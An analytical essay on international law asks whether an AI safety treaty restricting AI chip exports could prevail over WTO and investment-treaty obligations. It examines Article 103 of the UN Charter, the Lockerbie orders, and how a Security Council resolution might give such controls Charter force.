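# Could an International AI Safety Treaty Override Trade and Investment Obligations? Article 103 of the UN Charter and Its Limits

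## What an AI safety treaty would ask of trade, and which laws it would meet

Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, a UN member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Article 103 would not give an ordinary treaty on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) the same priority over trade and foreign investment agreements, because it covers only obligations under the Charter. An AI treaty could copy the wording of Article 103, but the clause would bind only the states that accept it.

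Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips, and a small number of companies make nearly all of these chips. A government can count chips, inspect them and stop them at a border, which it cannot easily do with software or ideas. Proposals to limit AI development by treaty therefore often rely on controls on chips. But firms also sell chips across borders, so these controls may conflict with trade rules that governments wrote without AI safety in mind.

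### Treaties, the Charter, trade and investment

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be legally binding, and a treaty obligation is something it requires a state to do or not do. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on how treaties bind states and relate to one another. A state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty, called a party, must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A non-party has no obligations under the treaty, and the parties cannot use it to cancel rights that a non-party holds against them under another agreement.

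The UN Charter is the founding treaty of the United Nations, and 193 states are parties to it. It created the General Assembly, where every member has a vote but resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. It also created the Security Council, which has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto. Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter contains no rules about technology, so an obligation to restrict AI chips would have to become a Charter obligation by some other route before Article 103 could apply.

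The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade agreements among its 166 members. The oldest, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), dates from 1947. Members promise, among other things, not to ban or ration imports and exports except on listed grounds, and not to favour one member's trade over another's. One of these grounds, the security exception, lets a state depart from its obligations for security reasons. A member that believes another has broken the rules can take the dispute to a WTO panel of adjudicators, which gives the first ruling. A state that loses and does not comply may face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports.

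Investment treaties protect companies and individuals from one state who put money into another. There are more than two thousand, most of them between two states. The host state typically promises to pay compensation if it takes an investor's property and to treat the investor fairly. The distinctive feature of these treaties is investor-state arbitration, in which the investor itself can sue the host state for damages before a tribunal of arbitrators, without waiting for its own government to act. Arbitration rarely stops a government from carrying out a policy, but it can make the policy expensive.

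No legislature keeps these treaties consistent, so a state can easily end up with conflicting obligations. On the narrow view, two obligations conflict only when a state cannot honour both, as when one treaty requires it to block a shipment and another requires it to let the same shipment go. On a broader view, rules also conflict when one forbids what another merely permits. Negotiators can address the problem in advance by writing a priority clause, which specifies which treaty prevails. An override occurs when a priority clause or Article 103 makes one treaty's obligations prevail over another's.

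### Where AI treaties stand

The first legally binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cap computing power, restrict chip sales or cover national defence, so it hardly affects trade in hardware. Its clause on its relation to other treaties is mainly of interest to drafters. The UN debates and summits of autumn 2026 did not produce a second binding treaty.

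There have been many calls for an AI safety treaty. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026; four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The most concrete suggestion came from Singapore. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A framework convention, like the UN's convention on climate change, lays down principles and sets up institutions. Balakrishnan also said that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, so his proposal falls short of a treaty that would cut off the supply of chips.

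In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway in favour of binding government oversight of the most advanced models. The declaration is political and creates no obligations of its own. The absence of the United States and China, noted in The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), weakens it further.

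The American position is the main obstacle to a treaty. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His government took the same position that week at the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of frontier AI. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

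The United States and China have agreed to something narrower. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that in September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither understanding limits trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that the summit left open.

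The UN moves slowly on AI. Its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance do not make rules. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, said in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the first chance to give them more power would come in a review in 2027 or 2028. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November with no binding rules. *UN Talks on AI Killer Robots End With No Binding Rules* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 128 states in that process agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed a binding treaty.

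A treaty strict enough to conflict with trade law is hypothetical for now, but the legal problem is less remote than that suggests. States already restrict chip exports under national law, and China has taken a complaint about American controls to the WTO. If governments negotiated a strict treaty, they would probably do so in a hurry and fail to specify how it relates to other treaties.

### What a strict treaty would require

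A complete draft of such a treaty exists, though no government has taken it up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the controls.

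The draft's central provision limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. Article IV prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps, and requires prior approval for runs above 10²². Checking these limits requires knowing where the chips are, so the next three articles regulate the hardware. Under Article V, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors must sit in a declared and monitored facility. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body to approve.

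Article VI is the part of the draft that bears on trade law. Monitoring begins at the factory, and production must stop wherever the Technical Body cannot track it. Parties may then sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, only if the Technical Body authorises and tracks the transaction. The terms depend on the item and its destination.

| Goods | To another party | To a non-party |
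|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under Article VI | Only with authorisation and tracking |

"Presumption of denial" is an export licensing term meaning that the authority refuses a licence unless the applicant shows why its case deserves an exception. The draft therefore stops short of a flat ban on sales to non-parties, which could matter in litigation. A state arguing that the treaty compelled it to refuse a sale would have to show that the Technical Body had not authorised it. Because the treaty binds states and the sellers are companies, each party would also need an export control, a national rule that forbids certain goods to leave the country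 without a licence. A foreign government or company would challenge that national rule rather than the treaty.

The different treatment of parties and non-parties is deliberate. Article I gives only parties the right to own or operate potentially dangerous chips, and Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, and arms-control treaties offer precedents. But the WTO agreements start from the opposite principle, that a member should not favour some members over others.

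Several other provisions would reach commerce less directly:

- Before a large training run, a party must hand over all the training code and give supervised access to the training data (Article IV). Some digital trade agreements protect source code against compulsory disclosure.
- Where the Technical Body cannot verify what AI hardware is doing, the hardware must be powered off (Article VII), whoever owns it.
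- Parties may not fund, host or publish prohibited research, or supply tools for it (Article VIII), which would affect services as well as goods.
- A state that withdraws must give up its larger chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable during a 12-month notice period (Article XV). Some of those clusters could belong to foreign companies.

None of the fifteen articles deals with conflicts between the agreement and other treaties. Article XI sets up a procedure only for disputes between parties about the agreement itself. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as a ground for acting against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. The commentary on the articles mentions the WTO once, in a footnote about how one treaty of unlimited duration came to replace another. It also notes that the US government may take private assets for public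 use if it pays compensation, but this is a rule of American constitutional law and not a defence to a claim under an investment treaty.

The gap is probably an oversight or a matter left for the lawyers, since Scher and colleagues were designing a system of verification. They offer their text as an illustration, leave much of the detail to annexes and expect separate agreements to cover different parts of it. But if a treaty does not address the point, the general rules of the Vienna Convention apply, and those rules give an AI treaty no advantage over a non-party's existing trade rights.

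Most other proposals are milder. The framework convention that Singapore raised would begin with principles and institutions. Scher and colleagues discuss, and reject as insufficient, plans that rely on government licensing of AI developers, better defences against misuse or a joint international project. Their own suggested route to the full agreement starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, followed by secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on chip controls come only at the third of six stages. A duty to give notice of a training run does not block shipments, so a treaty made up of such duties would raise few trade-law issues.

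A treaty could be stricter than the draft, which lets customers in non-party states rent computing power remotely from monitored data centres. The commentary considers closing that route, or ending the production of AI chips altogether. But the draft already restricts trade enough to raise the question of whether it could override trade obligations.

### The test case

Suppose states A, B and C are all WTO members. A and B are parties to an AI treaty with the trade provisions of the draft by Scher and colleagues, but C is not. A manufacturer in A applies for a licence to export 50,000 AI chips to a buyer in C. At about $30,000 per chip, in line with the draft's estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, the order is worth about $1.5 billion. A refuses the licence, citing the treaty, but continues to license the same chips for export to B. A also closes a data centre on its territory that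 an investor from C owns.

An order of this size is well within what the treaty is meant to cover. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations, by the draft's estimate. If 50,000 of them could work together with the same efficiency, they would reach it in under six hours.

The draft provides a less certain basis for closing the data centre. Article I denies chips to non-parties, but parties and non-parties are states, and the text does not settle whether the restriction covers a private company from a non-party that operates in a party's territory. The commentary on Article V allows private owners to keep their data centres, subject to monitoring. Article VII provides a stronger basis if the Technical Body has found that it cannot verify how the chips are used, but even then it only requires A to switch off the hardware, and closing the whole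 business goes further. Any adjudicator would want to know whether A had to close the data centre or chose to.

C's government could complain to a WTO panel about the refused chips. If A and C also have a free trade or digital trade agreement, C could probably use its dispute procedure as well. C could go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, only if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the matter. C could not use the AI treaty's own procedure, because Article XI is open only to parties. B could use that procedure, and might well have done so if A had granted the licence.

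If A and C have an investment treaty that provides for investor-state arbitration, the owner of the data centre can claim damages from A before a tribunal, whatever C's government decides to do about the chips. The owner could also challenge the closure in A's national courts, and the manufacturer that lost the $1.5 billion order could challenge the refusal of its licence there. If A belongs to a regional organisation with its own court, such as the European Union, that court could also hear questions about the same measures.

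The WTO panel and the investment tribunal would get their powers from different treaties, and neither would have to follow the other's ruling. State A could successfully defend the refused licence before a WTO panel and still have to pay compensation for the data centre.

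## How Article 103 of the UN Charter works

State A's lawyers would like a rule that puts A's duty to refuse the chip licence above its trade and investment obligations, wherever C or its investor brings a case. Article 103 is the closest international law comes to such a rule. Under it, if UN members' Charter obligations conflict with what they owe under "any other international agreement", the Charter obligations "shall prevail".

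Article 103 covers only the obligations of UN members, which are states. It applies when a member's obligation under the Charter conflicts with its obligation under another international agreement. The Charter obligation then prevails over the other without cancelling it. Lawyers have disagreed about most of these points, and Liivoja (2008) wrote in *The Scope of the Supremacy Clause of the United Nations Charter* that the provision's precise meaning "remains something of a mystery".

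### From the League Covenant to the Charter

The governments that drafted the Charter had a model in Article 20 of the Covenant, the 1919 treaty that founded the League of Nations. League members accepted that the Covenant cancelled all inconsistent obligations and understandings among themselves (*inter se*), and they promised not to enter into new ones. Treaties with non-members survived, but a state that had made any inconsistent promise before joining had to seek release from it.

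At the San Francisco conference in 1945, some delegates wanted no clause on inconsistent obligations. The committee in charge agreed on a text that its rapporteur called probably "the maximum of agreement attainable". According to drafting records that Liivoja cites, a version revised by the conference's committee of jurists put the Charter above members' other "international obligations" of any kind. The final text uses the narrower word "agreement". It also drops *inter se* and gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting ones instead of abrogating them.

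Article 103 applies whether the competing treaty was made before or after the Charter. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen considered it superfluous for earlier treaties between UN members, because a later treaty generally displaces an earlier one between the same parties. For treaties made after the Charter, Article 103 reverses that rule. Without it, two members could argue that their 1994 trade agreement had replaced an inconsistent Charter duty from 1945. The Vienna Convention preserves the Charter's priority by making its rules on successive treaties subject to Article 103.

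### Which obligations come from the Charter

The Charter itself requires members to settle their disputes peacefully and refrain from the threat or use of force (Article 2), and to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice in their own cases (Article 94). But Article 103 matters in practice mostly because Article 25 requires members to carry out Security Council decisions.

Article 25 of the Charter requires states to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. A state that does so is therefore performing a Charter obligation, even though the resolution that sets out what it must do is not part of the Charter and states do not ratify it. The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the General Assembly set up to develop and codify international law, accepted this reading. It concluded in its *Conclusions of the work of the Study Group* (2006) that Article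 103 covers the binding decisions of UN organs such as the Council as well as the text of the Charter.

The decision must also be valid. Kelsen and the British lawyer Derek Bowett both wrote that members have to carry out only decisions that the Council takes in accordance with the Charter. On that view, an unlawful resolution creates no Charter obligation, so Article 103 cannot give it priority. But no court has a general power to annul Council resolutions, so a state that disobeys on this ground is judging its own case.

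The General Assembly's recommendations create no obligation that could prevail over a treaty, but some of its resolutions do bind members. Article 17 requires members to pay the shares of the UN's expenses that the Assembly assigns them, so an assessment binds members in much the same way as a Council decision. *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, criticizes lawyers for discussing the provision only in connection with the Council. It uses the war in Ukraine as a case study to explore how Article 103 might apply to certain Assembly resolutions and to judgments of the International Court of Justice.

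The argument is easy to accept for judgments, because Article 94 requires members to comply with the Court's decisions in their own cases, much as Article 25 requires them to carry out the Council's decisions. For Assembly resolutions, it holds only if the Charter makes that resolution binding or if the resolution restates a duty already in the Charter, such as the ban on force. A resolution calling for limits on AI chips would meet neither condition, even if every member voted for it.

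### The Lockerbie orders

The leading authority on how Articles 25 and 103 work together is the International Court of Justice's 1992 order in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, a case that Libya brought against the United Kingdom. The dispute arose from the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988. In November 1991 Scotland's chief prosecutor charged two Libyans. The British and American governments then demanded that Libya surrender the accused, disclose all it knew and pay compensation.

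Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty against attacks on civil aircraft. Under Article 7, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said that it had chosen to prosecute, that its law prohibited the extradition of its nationals, and that Britain had refused to give the help with the investigation that the convention required.

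In January 1992 the Security Council adopted resolution 731, which urged Libya to respond to the demands but did not order it to. Libya went to the Court on 3 March and asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect a party's rights until judgment, to stop Britain from coercing it into giving up the two men. Three days after hearings ended on 28 March, the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The Council decided that Libya must comply and that all states must impose sanctions from 15 April. Paragraph 7 called on states to apply the resolution regardless of any rights or obligations under international agreements, existing contracts or licences.

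The Court invited both sides to comment on the resolution. Libya replied that the Council was infringing its rights under the convention and had called the situation a threat to peace only as a pretext. It added that neither the Council nor the Court ranked above the other. Britain replied that the resolution prevailed under Articles 25 and 103.

On 14 April, the day before the sanctions began, the International Court of Justice rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that Article 25 required both states to carry out Council decisions. On first examination, that duty extended to resolution 748, and under Article 103 it prevailed over the Montreal Convention. The court found that, whatever the position had been before the resolution, the rights Libya claimed were no longer suitable for interim protection. It issued a parallel order the same day in Libya's case against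 the United States.

A Security Council decision adopted in the middle of the case was enough to defeat Libya's request, even though the Montreal Convention had not changed between the end of the hearings and the order.

The Lockerbie orders are less conclusive than later citations suggest. The Court could not make definitive findings of fact or law at the interim stage, and it expressly left open the legal effect of resolution 748. It held in 1998 that it had jurisdiction, but the parties ended the cases by agreement in 2003, before it answered that question. Lockerbie is good authority that a Council decision prevails over a treaty when the decision appears valid, but it does not settle what happens when a state has had a full opportunity to prove that the decision was unlawful.

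### What counts as a conflict

Article 103 applies only "in the event of a conflict", but the Charter does not define "conflict". *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* (Yip, 2024) compares a narrow definition with a broader one. Under the narrow definition, which the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks formulated for treaties, two obligations conflict only if a state cannot honour both. The broader definition also covers conflicts between a duty and an exemption, and between a prohibition and a permission.

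In a common example, one treaty requires at least forty years of copyright protection and another requires at least fifty. A state can comply with both by granting fifty years, so the treaties do not conflict under the narrow definition. They do conflict under the broader definition, because a state that used its freedom under the first treaty to stop at forty years would breach the second.

The narrow definition lets treaties operate side by side and leaves fewer occasions for an override. Its weakness is that it always favours the stricter rule. If a permission can never conflict with a prohibition, a state that negotiated for a right to act will lose it to any treaty that forbids the act, without anyone considering which rule should have priority.

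The International Law Commission chose the broader definition, though its wording varies. Koskenniemi's *Fragmentation of international law* (2006), which he completed as chairman of the Commission's study group, treats any two rules that suggest different ways of dealing with a problem as being in conflict. The group's agreed conclusions are somewhat narrower, requiring that the two rules "point to incompatible decisions so that a choice must be made". Neither text is binding, and the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) presents the conclusions as practical guidelines for lawyers who face such problems.

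Lockerbie fits the broader definition better than the narrow one. Libya could have complied with both resolution 748 and Article 7 of the Montreal Convention by handing over the suspects, since extradition was one of the two courses Article 7 allowed. The resolution took away Libya's freedom to choose the other. The Court did not discuss definitions, but it cited Article 103 in declining to protect that freedom.

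Yip rejects both definitions because they compare the wording of rules without their context. International law forbids an aggressor to use force against another state, yet it requires an aggressor that has occupied territory to maintain public order there, which may require force. The second rule can therefore require what the first prohibits, but lawyers apply both without treating them as a conflict because the rules have different and compatible aims. For Yip, a conflict exists only when people who apply two rules in context find that the rules should not operate together with equal legal force. This fairly describes how lawyers behave, but it would give a judge little guidance when the parties disagree about whether the rules should operate together in that way.

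The definition of conflict could matter to State A. Suppose the AI treaty's Technical Body has refused to authorise the sale to C, and WTO law requires A to allow it. A cannot comply with both rules, so they conflict on any ordinary legal definition. If the AI treaty only permitted A to refuse, A could comply with both treaties by granting the licence, and the rules would conflict only on the broader definition. Even when two obligations clearly conflict, Article 103 does not apply unless one of them comes from the Charter.

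### What happens to the losing treaty

When a Charter obligation prevails over a conflicting treaty obligation, the state must perform the Charter obligation, but the other treaty remains in force. According to the International Law Commission, the conflicting rule becomes "inapplicable" only to the extent of the conflict. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts on the law of treaties, had taken the same view in 1963, when he held that such a treaty might be impossible to enforce but was not void.

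If the UN Security Council ordered an embargo on AI chip sales to one country, Article 103 would displace the WTO rules that protect those sales. It would not affect tariffs on the country's textiles or chip sales to anyone else. Once the Council lifted the embargo, the displaced rules would apply again without any new agreement.

The Australian jurist Daniel O'Connell suggested that Article 103 might do no more than prevent members from invoking an inconsistent treaty before UN organs. Lockerbie does not disprove this, because the International Court of Justice is a UN organ. WTO panels and investment tribunals are not, so on O'Connell's reading a state could still rely on the inconsistent treaty there. But the text of Article 103 gives his reading little support, because it ranks the obligations themselves and does not mention any forum. His reading would also defeat the purpose of sanctions,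 which customs officers and airlines have to apply long before any case reaches a court.

### Disputed limits

Article 103 refers to "obligations", so it is unclear whether it applies when the Council authorises states to do something without requiring it. On a literal reading it does not, since a state that ignores an authorisation breaks no Charter duty. The contrary argument is that Article 103 should cover authorisations because the Council depends on states that volunteer. The drafters expected members to place armed forces at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. If other treaties could prevent willing states from acting, the Council could do little.

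In *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply*, Kolb (2004) describes the provision's main aim as securing effective UN action for peace, which favours the wider reading. Britain's highest court adopted that reading in *Al-Jedda* (2007). The argument from purpose is persuasive for military operations, where the Council has no real alternative to authorization, but less so for export controls, because the Council can order an embargo and often has.

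Another dispute is whether Charter obligations prevail over customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The argument against is that Article 103 mentions only agreements, even though the drafters had a wider phrase before them in 1945. The International Law Commission cautiously concluded that Charter obligations "may also prevail" over custom, citing the Charter's constitutional character and the established practice of states and UN organs. Koskenniemi had put the point more firmly in his study.

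In 1962 Percy Spender, an Australian judge at the International Court of Justice, pointed out that what a UN organ does is not necessarily evidence of what the member states agreed to, which weakens the appeal to practice. The dispute over customary law will often make no difference, because most customary rules already give way to a treaty between the states concerned. It has little effect on the refused licence, since the WTO's rules are treaty rules. It could matter more for the closed data centre, because customary law also protects foreign investors.

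Contracts raise a similar problem. A loan from one government to another may be an agreement between states even if national law governs it, as Danish law governed Denmark's 1966 loan to Malawi. An order for 50,000 chips is different because the seller and the buyer are companies. Council practice seems to support applying Article 103 to such contracts. In August 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq regardless of existing contracts and licences, and Liivoja lists 17 later resolutions, up to December 2000, with clauses on existing rights and obligations.

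Liivoja points out that only member states have obligations under the Charter, so private companies have none that could conflict with their contracts. National law may still give effect to a state's obligations and so bind companies. On this view, when a Security Council resolution includes a clause about contracts, each government must use its own law to stop companies from performing the contracts it covers. Article 103 then protects the government against complaints under other treaties. The law that governs the contract determines whether a seller owes the buyer damages.

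Agreements with states outside the UN are a smaller category than in 1945, but they matter for chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory but is not a UN member. Hong Kong, Macao and the European Union are also WTO members in their own right but not UN members. The words "any other international agreement" are wide enough to include agreements with all of them, especially as the drafters dropped the Covenant's *inter se*. However, the general rule that protects a non-party's rights weighs against this reading.

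Waldock reported in 1964 that the more general opinion lay between these positions. On this view, a UN member must not perform an agreement that conflicts with the Charter, but a non-member that is party to the agreement can still hold it responsible for the breach. He advised the Commission not to take a side. The Canadian lawyer Ronald St John Macdonald argued that the non-member might lose even this claim, because it knew or should have known that the member's Charter obligations came first. His argument is plausible for a state that freely chose to deal with a UN member, but it comes close to binding non-members to the Charter without their consent.

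The last limit comes from peremptory norms, also called *jus cogens*, which are rules that no treaty may break. The International Law Commission's examples include the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. A treaty that conflicts with one of these norms is void, a harsher result than under Article 103. The Commission found a clash between these norms and the Charter "difficult to contemplate", since nearly every state has accepted the Charter and the Council must act in accordance with its purposes. Alipour and Szalai (2022), in *Questions of General International Law*, put more weight on the limit, arguing that certain fundamental norms restrict the Council's powers despite Article 103.

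A case from 1993 suggests that a clash between a Council decision and a peremptory norm is easier to imagine than the Commission thought. Bosnia and Herzegovina told the International Court of Justice that it was the victim of genocide and that a Council arms embargo prevented it from defending itself. Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, wrote that Article 103 could not give a Council decision priority over a peremptory norm. The Court as a whole did not rule on the point. Neither free trade in computer chips nor AI safety is a peremptory norm, so this limit would affect an AI regime only if enforcing it involved something like aggression or torture.

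### Why a treaty negotiated at the UN does not qualify

If Singapore's proposal succeeds, governments may negotiate an AI convention at the UN with support from UN staff, and the General Assembly may adopt the text. The convention's obligations would still not be obligations under the Charter, because states would owe them only through ratifying the convention.

When the General Assembly adopts a treaty, it only settles the wording that states may then accept or refuse. It adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Registering a treaty with the UN does not give it priority over other treaties either, since Article 102 of the Charter requires members to register every treaty they make, and the WTO agreements also appear in the UN's treaty series.

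An AI convention is an "other international agreement" under Article 103. State A's duty to refuse C the chips would arise under one such agreement, and C's right to buy them under another. Article 103 does not rank the two because neither arises under the Charter.

A supporter of the convention could reply that the Charter contains general duties and the convention only specifies how to carry them out. In Article 56, members pledge to act jointly and separately, in cooperation with the UN, to achieve the aims in Article 55, which include solving international economic, social and health problems. The UN's first purpose is to maintain peace and take collective measures against threats to it. On this view, if uncontrolled AI is such a threat, these duties now require limits on chips.

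This reply has some judicial support. In the Court's 1971 proceedings on Namibia, Vice-President Fouad Ammoun wrote in a separate opinion that obligations under the Charter include those resulting from its purposes. The reply also resembles the accepted reasoning about Council decisions, in which a general Charter duty takes its content from a document outside the Charter.

Article 56 differs from Article 25 in who may decide what members must do. In Article 25, members agreed in advance to carry out what the Council decides, but no article contains a similar promise to carry out whatever a treaty conference agrees. Article 56 requires members to cooperate but lets them choose how. A state could satisfy it by funding safety research, sharing information about accidents or negotiating a different treaty, while still selling chips to C. Article 56 therefore does not conflict with WTO law, even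 on the broader definition of conflict, because it does not address chip sales.

The reply would also give Charter rank to far too many treaties. The preamble to the WTO's founding agreement lists higher living standards and full employment as aims, as does Article 55 of the Charter. If serving the Charter's purposes were enough, C could claim Charter rank for its trade rights as easily as A could for its AI obligations, and Article 103 could not settle which prevailed. The Court treated even the Montreal Convention as an agreement that had to yield, although it had a better claim because it was meant to suppress violent attacks on aircraft and was negotiated at a conference convened by the UN's civil aviation agency.

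C's lack of consent is a further obstacle. C joined the UN but rejected the AI convention. If the convention could defeat C's trade rights because it elaborates the Charter, its parties would in effect have changed what C accepted when it joined. Changes to the Charter that bind every member require an amendment under Article 108, which two thirds of the members must ratify, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Willing states cannot bypass that procedure by making a separate treaty.

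The general duties can still affect how a trade rule is interpreted. The International Law Commission recommends reading rules on the same issue as compatible where possible, so a lawyer for A could cite the Charter's purposes to support a broad reading of a trade exception. This argument fails if the trade rule is clear.

Article 103 could even work against an AI treaty. If parties relied on the self-defence clause in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft to use force that the Charter does not allow, its ban on force in Article 2 would prevail over any treaty provision that required the attack.

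## Giving AI rules Charter force through the Security Council

If the Security Council ordered UN members to stop selling AI chips to C, State A would have a Charter duty to refuse the chip licence. An AI treaty alone cannot create that duty. C could not object that it had not joined the AI treaty, because it accepted Article 25 when it joined the UN.

### From a threat to an order

The Council's power to give such orders comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council can find one even when no state is hostile. In resolution 2177 (2014), it found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa threatened international peace and security. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be a comparable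 danger, since it could harm many countries without anyone intending it. But the Ebola resolution imposed no sanctions, and members have resisted treating some diffuse risks as security matters. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security.

After finding a threat, the Council can choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as a complete or partial interruption of economic relations. An embargo on chips would be an ordinary measure. A duty to license training runs would be less ordinary, but the list in Article 41 begins with the words "may include". In *Tadić* (1995), the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the list as open when they held that the Council could use Article 41 to create a criminal court.

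States must obey a Council resolution only if its wording is binding. "Decides" normally creates a duty and "calls upon" normally makes a recommendation, but neither term is conclusive. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the other circumstances. A careful drafter would therefore invoke Chapter VII and write that the Council "decides that all States shall" take the required action.

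Article 25 then obliges members to comply, and Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all or only some of them must act. The Council could address an order only to the few states that make advanced chips. Article 48 also requires members to carry out Council decisions through the international agencies they belong to. Article 103 puts the resulting duty above a trade agreement only after these steps.

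### What a resolution would have to contain

The operative sentence, the one that instructs states, would largely determine whether Article 103 protected A's refusal to license the 50,000 chips.

| What the Council does | What A must do | Does Article 103 cover the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls upon states to follow the AI treaty's export terms | Nothing | No, because a recommendation creates no obligation |
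| Decides that all states shall maintain effective export controls on AI chips | Operate a licensing system | Doubtful, because A could operate one and still approve the sale |
| Decides that states shall export AI chips only with the treaty's Technical Body's approval | Refuse unless the body approves | Yes, if the body has not approved |
| Decides that all states shall prevent sales of listed AI chips to C | Refuse | Yes |

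A general duty to control exports leaves each licensing decision to the government. C could argue that A chose to refuse the licence, and that nothing in the Charter prevented A from honouring its trade obligations. A ban that names C avoids this argument, as does a ban that depends on the Technical Body's approval, although the latter would subject every UN member to a body that only some had joined.

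The resolution would also need to define the chips, probably by performance, and set up a committee to update the definition. It should cover indirect sales; otherwise the buyer in C could order through a dealer in a third country. It would need a clause on existing contracts, like the one in the Lockerbie sanctions. The Council went further in resolution 687 (1991) on Iraq, which required states to ensure that Iraqi parties could not bring claims over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. A similar clause would help the manufacturer in A if the buyer sued for non-delivery.

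Resolutions often ask states to act "consistent with international law", a phrase that could undo much of this. In an operative paragraph on chip exports, C would read it as preserving its WTO rights. The resolution would also need a separate paragraph on closing the data centre, because an export ban does not require A to close anything on its territory.

### Iran, weapons materials and North Korea

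The Council has already overridden a right that a state claimed under a technology treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises its parties' "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Iran maintained that this right included enriching uranium. In resolution 1696 of July 2006, the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, including research. Although the resolution used the word "demands", the Council stated that it was acting under Article 40, the Chapter VII provision on provisional measures, to make the suspension mandatory. Resolution 1737, adopted that December under Article 41, used the word "decides" and banned the supply of listed nuclear and missile items to Iran.

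In the resolutions, the Council forbade Iran from doing peaceful as well as military work because outsiders could not be confident of telling the two apart. Supporters of limits on AI training make much the same argument. Iran's critics denied that the treaty gave it an unconditional right to enrich, so the resolutions do not prove that the Council set aside a universally accepted right. Resolution 1737 took many of its banned items from the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states. A coalition's list of controlled AI chips could become binding in the same way.

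The Council imposed broader duties on every state in resolution 1540 (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. All states must refrain from supporting such actors' efforts to obtain these weapons, prohibit those efforts in national law, and maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports of related materials. The resolution names no target country and has no expiry date. The Council still reviews how it operates. China Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reported on a briefing in March about the committee that oversees the resolution.

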